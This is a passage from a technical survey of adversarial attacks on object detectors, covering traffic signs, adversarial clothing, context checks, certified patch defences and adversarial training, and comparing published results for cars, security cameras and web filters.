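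| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10%, with an added smoothness term |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where the patterns work better. Cars that brake gently also have to start farther away. From 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, and one braking at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36. With gentle braking, the original FTE pattern made the car run the sign in 20% of trials under the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software and in 50% under Autoware's, but it never did so with hard braking. The 0% result in the main test therefore depends partly on how hard the car brakes.

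It also doesn't extend to pedestrians. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern digitally. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. They don't report how often the car hit a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the pattern may not explain all the collisions.

The simulation may understate the attacks, because it dropped each detection independently within a distance range. Real misses come in longer runs, and long runs make a tracker lose a sign. On the other hand, the redesigned patterns were white-box attacks, which require knowledge of the detector.

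The simulated car also had no second sensor to check the camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's pedestrian detections with those of a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They expect this to make attacks harder but not to solve the problem. A car could also use a map to identify a stop sign that its camera missed, but a map can't show where pedestrians are.

Tests still rarely include the car's resulting movement. *AD²* (2026) reports very little research of this kind on end-to-end driving systems, which learn to drive from sensor data without a separate detector and planner. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such tests on real hardware.

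### Signs that commercial cars remember

Many ordinary cars have a camera that recognises traffic signs and displays them to the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three speed limits, including one that could do both. The team used the attack methods RP2, SIB and FTE to design patterns against two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

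Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations, both stop signs shown to the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. FTE failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported that it worked on an unnamed commercial car.

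The team then looked for a memory of signs. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly after 60 seconds, far longer than an ordinary tracker would remember it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could store it. Wang, Xie and colleagues express this as

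SysHA = Π (fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Here d is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, divided into n ranges, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate in range i. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the car has to store the sign in each range. With five chances in total and a 50% success rate at each, the attack hides the sign about 3% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so its chance is 97% with the same figures.

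| White-box attack | Average success per frame | Success after allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The right-hand column is an estimate from tests on research detectors, averaged over several speeds and storage times. The formula treats the chances as independent, so the true rates could be higher if failures cluster.

Poor transfer to an unfamiliar detector may explain much of why the attacks failed on the commercial cars. Memory doesn't fully explain it, because the one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns and the only car that was fooled had memory.

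Two features of the test also limit what we can conclude about normal driving. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had far more chances to recognise each sign than they would on a road. The team also judged success by the sign on the display rather than by whether the car braked.

### Checking whether objects belong together

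A pipeline can also run a context consistency check, which compares the objects within one frame. For example, a speed limit sign is unusual in the middle of an intersection, so a system that detects one there might flag it as a possibly altered stop sign.

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) turns the detector's final labels into a sentence and uses a language model to check whether the objects normally occur together. It needs only those labels, so it works with any detector. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) instead uses information from inside Faster R-CNN about how each region relates to other objects and the background. For each class, a small network learns to reproduce the normal pattern of these relationships, and a large reproduction error suggests an attack.

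Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *ADC* that an attacker who knows about this second kind of check can often defeat it. ADC is an adaptive attack, one that takes account of the defence, and it looks for small changes to the whole image that fool the detector and make the relationships look normal. For example, when it made the detector label a car as a television, the detector also reported a table in the parking lot.

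Their results for hiding objects are below. The check was set to flag 10% of unaltered images by mistake.

| Images and attack | Fooled the detector | Of these, passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary | 98.6% | 30.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, adaptive | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| COCO, ordinary | 97.3% | 11.2% |
| COCO, adaptive | 90.8% | 75.5% |

On COCO, the adaptive attack therefore achieved both aims in about 69% of attempts, while the ordinary attack did so in about 11%. In a test on PASCAL VOC, the attackers didn't have the defender's models and trained their own copies on different images. Hiding attacks still fooled the detector 85.3% of the time, and 86.6% of those images passed the check.

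The context check caught most of the ordinary hiding attacks, although Yin and colleagues say hiding an object generally doesn't violate context, because a street without a pedestrian is normal. The check examines the detector's internal features, so it may have responded to side effects of the altered pixels elsewhere in the image. A check that used only the final labels would have less information.

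A content-constrained attacker has another advantage because they can often choose a scene where the missing object would not be expected. Genuine scenes can also contain odd combinations of objects, so a strict check will cause false alarms.

### Cars, security cameras and web filters

For an attacker who wants to hide an object, the three settings differ mainly in how many chances the system has to detect it and how much time it has to do so.

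| System | Chances to detect the object | What hiding it requires | What can still happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Many frames before the last point at which it can brake | Misses at the distances that matter | A driver or another sensor may react |
| Security camera | Every frame while the person is in view | Too few detections to trigger the alarm | Someone may review the recording |
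| Web filter | Often one decision per picture or page | One miss | Users may report it, or a later scan may catch it |

A car has to detect an object early enough, and a correct box at 5 metres may be useless. A security alarm can sound at any point while a burglar is in view, and more cameras give it more chances. Under the 3-in-5 rule, with detections in a quarter of frames, a person who stayed in view for ten seconds would avoid the alarm only about once in 700 attempts if frames were independent. But frames aren't independent, and clothes that work well from the front could protect someone who walks straight towards the camera for the whole ten seconds. The success rates in the clothing tests are averages over frames, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

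A web filter is usually under less time pressure than a car, but it doesn't get a camera's repeated views of the same object. If it misses a prohibited picture, people can see it at once. If a browser's phishing detector misses a fake login page, the victim may enter a password before anyone reports the page. Video is an exception, because a service that checks many frames of an upload has many chances to detect prohibited content. Services can also check the account or web address behind an image.

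### Incidents outside research

Evidence of real attacks is strongest for web filters, because criminals have got many phishing pages past detectors, mostly by simple means. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no adversarial examples, but this is weak evidence that cars and security cameras haven't been attacked, since the database contains only reported failures. A driver whose car ignored a sign might not suspect the pattern on it, and a burglar whom a camera missed may never be noticed.

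The attacks on cars described above were all tests by researchers, but perception errors can contribute to deaths without an attacker. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a crash in March 2018 in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian crossing the road in poor light. They say the investigation showed that the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors.

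## Which defences hold when the attacker may change everything else?

Researchers have not yet shown that any detector can withstand an attacker who must keep only the payload and may change everything else. The best training method tested so far raised one detector's average precision against adversarial clothing from almost zero to about 60. Formal guarantees against patches cover a single patch that leaves part of the object visible. Most defences depend on the attacker being limited in some way, such as to small changes or to one area, and lose much of their effect without that limit. Measures outside the model, such as a second sensor or a ban after a failed attempt, don't need such a limit, but each suits only some systems.

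### Small changes to the whole image

Adversarial training is the most common defence. It replaces the usual training goal with

minimise over θ: E[ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the model's parameters and E is the average over the training images. At each step, an attack such as PGD alters the images to raise the loss L, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower L on the altered images. The resulting model may resist the attacks used in training much better than it resists other attacks.

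Another approach limits how strongly the detector can react to any small change. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt the one-stage detector SSD from layers that obey

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

A layer of this kind can't enlarge a change that passes through it. In an ordinary network, ten layers that each doubled a change would multiply it by 1,024. LipSSD doesn't limit every layer in this way. One pooling layer can triple a change, and the final layers that position the boxes have no limit. A looser version, SLipSSD, is more accurate on unaltered images.

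The table shows mean average precision (mAP) on PASCAL VOC when the total change to an image has an L2 norm of at most 5. The adversarial training used only the attacks on classes and on boxes, not the two TOG attacks.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
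| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Every defence lowered the score on unaltered images by at least 13 points. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. No detector in the table scored above 17 under the attack on classes.

The results look better on KITTI, a set of driving images. LipSSD scored 76.8 on unaltered images, only 3 points below SSD, and at least 65.3 under every attack, while SSD fell to between 20.9 and 34.8. But these attacks could change a 1024 × 1024 image by an L2 norm of at most 1. Spread evenly over the image, that is about a seventh of one brightness level on a scale of 255. With a limit of 3, the attack on boxes reduced LipSSD to 48.9.

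Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the finished detector runs at the normal speed.

A defence that holds within an L2 limit may still fail against patches, which can far exceed that limit. On a 300 × 300 image, the size used for PASCAL VOC, changing 33 pixels by half the brightness range uses up the limit of 5. A patch that changes 4% of the pixels by the same amount produces a change with an L2 norm of about 52. Lébé and colleagues did not test patches, so their results don't show whether LipSSD would resist one.

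### Finding and removing a patch

A defender who expects a patch can try to find it and black it out before the image reaches the detector. SAC uses a separate network trained to outline patches. Jedi and LGS also mask or suppress suspicious areas, while FNC smooths unusual values inside the detector.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested ten patch defences against attackers with full knowledge of each one. The table shows average precision for the class "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with Faster R-CNN as the detector. The patch is by Thys and colleagues, the texture is by Hu, Huang and colleagues, and the camouflage is a later design that resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. For the texture and camouflage tests, the team dressed a 3D model of a person in the pattern and placed it in photographs of real scenes.

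| Defence | Patch | Texture | Camouflage | Unaltered photographs | Unaltered 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 96.8 | 81.9 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 86.4 |

Jedi recovered 27 points against the patch but lost 4 points on unaltered photographs. LGS did worse than no defence. None of the ten defences scored above 6 against clothing.

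Part of the reason is that a defence that recognises an adversarial outfit and blacks it out also removes most of the person. Removal works only when the pattern is small compared with the object, and a content-constrained attacker has no reason to keep it small.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Some defences look for image features that are rare in ordinary pictures. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, describe the ideal version as a function that moves any input to the nearest one that could have come from the normal data. Nobody knows how to write that function, so they approximated it with three checks:

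- A frequency check blacks out rectangles full of fine detail, unless a depth map shows a real edge there.
- A saturation check blacks out pixels surrounded by many different strong colours.
- A colour check replaces colours that hardly ever appear in the training images. It allows 1,362 of 4,096 colour groups.

The defence needs no retraining. The team tested it with Faster R-CNN on images from the driving simulator CARLA, first against an ordinary patch attack and then against two adaptive ones. One adaptive attack used a grey patch divided by a white cross to avoid strong colours and break up the rectangle. The other kept its colours within the permitted range at every step. The table shows mAP.

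| Checks in use | No attack | Ordinary attack | Grey patch | Permitted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.67 | 19.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Frequency only | 44.67 | 33.67 | 31.33 | 18.33 |
| All three | 44.67 | 44.33 | 38.00 | 43.33 |

The frequency check alone seems to recover more than half of the accuracy lost to the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows about the check can push accuracy below that of the undefended detector. The check would look successful in a paper that reported only the ordinary attack.

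The three checks did better together, but the most effective attack against them came from an outside evaluation team. Feng and colleagues say stronger attacks may exist, such as ones that include the checks in the loss or run for more than 100 steps. The defended detector would therefore score at most 38.00 under the best possible attack.

Their results also provide little evidence about hiding objects, because the ordinary attack reduced the undefended detector's mAP mainly by adding false boxes, which rose from 0.81 to 7.2 per image. The share of objects without a matching box rose only from 43.72% to 44.89%.

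Many defences appear strong because the attack used to test them can't make progress. A step such as blacking out pixels often has no useful gradient, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. An adaptive attacker can treat that step as leaving the image unchanged when calculating the gradient, but still apply it when checking the result. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers found to be weaker than reported. They argue that these defences exploited weaknesses in standard optimisation methods and did not remove the adversarial inputs. Even for small changes, finding the worst one is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so a failed attack can't prove that a model is safe.

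### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first such defence against patches that hide objects, and it adapted classifiers that already resisted patches. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certified many more objects with a simpler method.

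ObjectSeeker draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and an ordinary detector runs once with each part blacked out. If there is one patch and some line misses it, blacking out the part that contains the patch removes every pixel the attacker controls. The detector's output for the remaining part therefore does not depend on what the attacker printed.

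Suppose a pedestrian with a patch on the chest fills a box of 100 by 300 pixels. With the upper part of the image blacked out, the detector finds a "person" box of 100 by 150 pixels around the legs. The patch can't affect this box.

One object may produce many such partial boxes, so ObjectSeeker has to delete duplicates. It also runs the detector on the full image and deletes a partial box if a full-image box of the same class covers more than a share τ of it. An attacker could exploit this by creating a false full-image box that causes the deletion of the good partial one. But the false box must cover most of the partial box, so it must also cover part of the pedestrian. If m is the partial box and g is the pedestrian's true box, the share of g that the false box covers is more than

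(τ · area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

In the example, with τ = 0.8, this is (0.8 · 15,000 − 0) / 30,000 = 0.4. If ObjectSeeker keeps the partial box instead, that box covers half of the pedestrian. ObjectSeeker then merges similar partial boxes into larger ones, which can't reduce that share. Either way, the output includes a "person" box over more than 40% of the pedestrian.

A program certifies an object only if this calculation gives a result above a chosen threshold for every patch position that the rules allow. The deployed detector doesn't need to be given the patch's size or shape, but the certificate applies only to the sizes, shapes and positions checked. For example, Xiang and colleagues considered a square covering 2% of the image at any position over the object, and a rectangle covering 1% of the image far from the object.

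With a single 1% patch far from the object, DetectorGuard could certify only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% of those in COCO. ObjectSeeker certified about 10 to 40 percentage points more, depending on the dataset and patch position. Even a 40-point gain would bring the PASCAL VOC figure to only about 70%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 1%.

The method's main drawback is computing time. It needs 4k + 1 runs of the detector per image, or 41 runs with ten lines in each direction. Median smoothing, an earlier method that certifies detectors against small L2 changes, is slower still. According to Lébé and colleagues, its developers used 2,000 runs for one detection.

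ObjectSeeker also guarantees less than what is usually counted as a correct detection. It guarantees a box of the right class over part of the object, but that box could be far too large and have an IoU below 0.5. This is enough for an alarm that responds to any "person" box, but a car that has to steer around the person needs a more accurate position.

### Why clothing and web pages fall outside the guarantee

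The proof requires a part of the image that contains enough of the object and none of the attacker's pixels. An adversarial outfit that covers a person from neck to ankles leaves only the head and hands uncovered. If the head takes up 5% of the person's box and the detector can recognise a person from the head alone, the guaranteed cover is 0.8 · 0.05, or 4%, and a patterned hat could remove even that. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the whole object, arguing that nobody could detect an invisible object. But people can still see a person in patterned clothes, even though the attacker controls every visible pixel of the clothes.

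Two patches can also defeat the basic method without touching the person. An attacker could put one tall poster to the left of the person and another to the right, both reaching from above the head to below the feet. Any line that puts both posters on the blacked-out side puts the person there too. Xiang and colleagues focus on a single patch but also discuss defences against several.

On a phishing page the attacker chooses every pixel, so removing the attacker's pixels would remove the whole page. An advert from an ad network may be unaltered, but the publisher controls everything around it. Blacking out everything on one side of a horizontal or vertical line leaves a strip across the full width or height of the page, so if the advert is in the middle, some of the publisher's pixels remain.

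The certified share is an average over a fixed set of photographs, but a content-constrained attacker can choose the scene and needs only one in which the detector has no certificate for the object. If 70% of objects in a dataset have a certificate, the attacker can start by looking at the other 30%, although an object without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to hide.

### Training detectors against clothing

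PBCAT, the training method by Li and colleagues, has no guarantee but gave the best results in their tests. For each training image, it places a square patch at a random position within an object's box, because the detector could otherwise learn to use the patch to locate the box. PBCAT then divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where changes have the most effect on the loss. It can change pixels in these squares by up to 64/255, and pixels anywhere in the image by up to 4/255. Half of the objects get no patch, so the detector also learns from ordinary ones.

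The table shows average precision for Faster R-CNN under the same three attacks as before.

| Training | Patch | Texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes to the whole image only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against a patch. Training on faint changes alone did better against both kinds of clothing than all ten patch defences, and better than combining faint changes with whole patches. Using small squares made the largest difference against clothing.

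A more direct method would be to train on unrestricted patterns as large as an outfit. When the team doubled the patch's width in a version with fewer squares, average precision fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against the texture. They suggest that very large patterns destroy too much information about the object for the detector to learn from.

Full PBCAT scored 95.4 on unaltered photographs, compared with 96.2 for ordinary training. It saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as comparable to that of ordinary training. However, PBCAT starts from a backbone that has already had adversarial training, which requires computation of its own.

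These figures are more convincing than those for patch removal because PBCAT adds no step that blocks gradients, so an ordinary white-box attack can compute them through the whole detector. Stronger attacks may still exist. In earlier work by Wu and colleagues, a patch optimised against YOLOv2 hid people from Faster R-CNN better than one optimised against Faster R-CNN itself, which shows that Faster R-CNN can be hard to optimise against.

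The results also vary between detectors. With PBCAT, the one-stage detector FCOS scored 58.0 against the patch, only 4 points more than with ordinary training, and 26.0 against the camouflage. DN-DETR, a transformer, scored 56.8 against the camouflage but 16.8 against the texture. An attacker who knew which detector was in use could choose the outfit that works best against it.

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because these attacks usually work less well in the real world. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothes, and report that it found the wearers in most frames. None of the tests let the attacker freely choose the pose, background and other objects as well as the clothes, so the scores don't measure security against a full content-constrained attacker.

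### Starting with one system

The tests on cars support Gilmer and colleagues' advice to secure a particular system against a realistic threat before looking for a general defence. Detectors often missed signs with published patterns, but the simulated car always stopped for them because most misses happened at distances that hardly mattered for braking. A defence that raised the average detection rate might improve detection only at those distances. A defender who knows the car's speed, brakes and tracker can instead concentrate on the distances where a miss would cause an accident.

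The *LipSSD* results also support Gilmer and colleagues' advice to test models on kinds of change left out of training. SSD with adversarial training did better than the combined defence on the two attacks used in training, but worse on vanishing and mislabelling. Testing only on the training attacks would have favoured the detector that did worse on unfamiliar ones. PBCAT passed a similar test on adversarial clothing, which was absent from its training images.

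Withheld changes are easier to evaluate than worst-case attacks, because researchers can apply them and count the errors. However, Gilmer and colleagues warn that random changes usually affect a model less than optimised ones. A model can also learn to handle one family of changes very well without becoming secure in general. Networks trained on distorted text, for example, can read such text better than people can. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for security, because a content-constrained attacker can use a kind of change that no test covers.

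### Measures outside the model

A system's designer may be able to stop an attack without improving the detector. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command, which would alert the owner to a hidden one.

Extra sensors can help if an attacker finds it hard to fool all of them together. Apple's Face ID uses a depth map as well as a picture of the face, yet Gilmer and colleagues note that attackers have fooled it too. Feng and colleagues tried using depth to reject boxes of an implausible size. This reduced false boxes but also lost some real objects, which they blame on poor labels in the data. A sensor used only to reject boxes can't defeat a vanishing attack, because the box is already missing. To protect a pedestrian in adversarial clothes, the car must be able to brake on lidar data even when the camera detects nobody.

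*Limits on queries* make trial and error harder. Suppose each prohibited picture has a 1% chance of passing a filter, and the site closes an account the first time it catches one. The attacker would lose 99 accounts on average before a picture got through. The limits don't help if the attacker can test pictures elsewhere. Anyone can download an ad blocker and attack it in private, and adversarial clothes were designed using publicly available detectors. But an attacker who can't query the real system has to rely on transfer, which was often poor in the clothing tests.

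*User reports* can correct a filter's mistakes after publication, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a site with good reporting might be able to use a fairly weak filter. This depends on who sees the content, since bystanders may report an abusive picture but people watching a pirated boxing match have good reason not to report it.

Context checks, which look for unlikely combinations of objects, are another possible layer, but adaptive attacks have passed them in most cases.

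### The value of research on small changes

Gilmer and colleagues accept further research on small perturbations but suggest presenting it as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, since the errors an optimiser finds are still worth removing. Ian Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such research is useful if it reveals how deep networks work, and that it may later help with the security problems the paper describes.

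Li and colleagues' results partly contradict Gilmer and colleagues' view that defences against small perturbations do not work against other attacks. On Faster R-CNN, a defence developed only for small perturbations raised average precision against adversarial clothing by 30 to 39 points, while defences designed for physical patches barely helped. One of PBCAT's main components comes from the small-perturbation defence.

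The benefit did not extend to every detector. On DN-DETR, training on small changes raised average precision against the patch from 2.4 to 23.5 but left it at about zero against both kinds of clothing. On FCOS, the same training helped against clothing but lowered average precision against the patch from 53.9 to 29.9. Robustness to small changes can therefore be a useful starting point for a defence against content-constrained attackers, but each detector still needs to be tested against the larger attacks.
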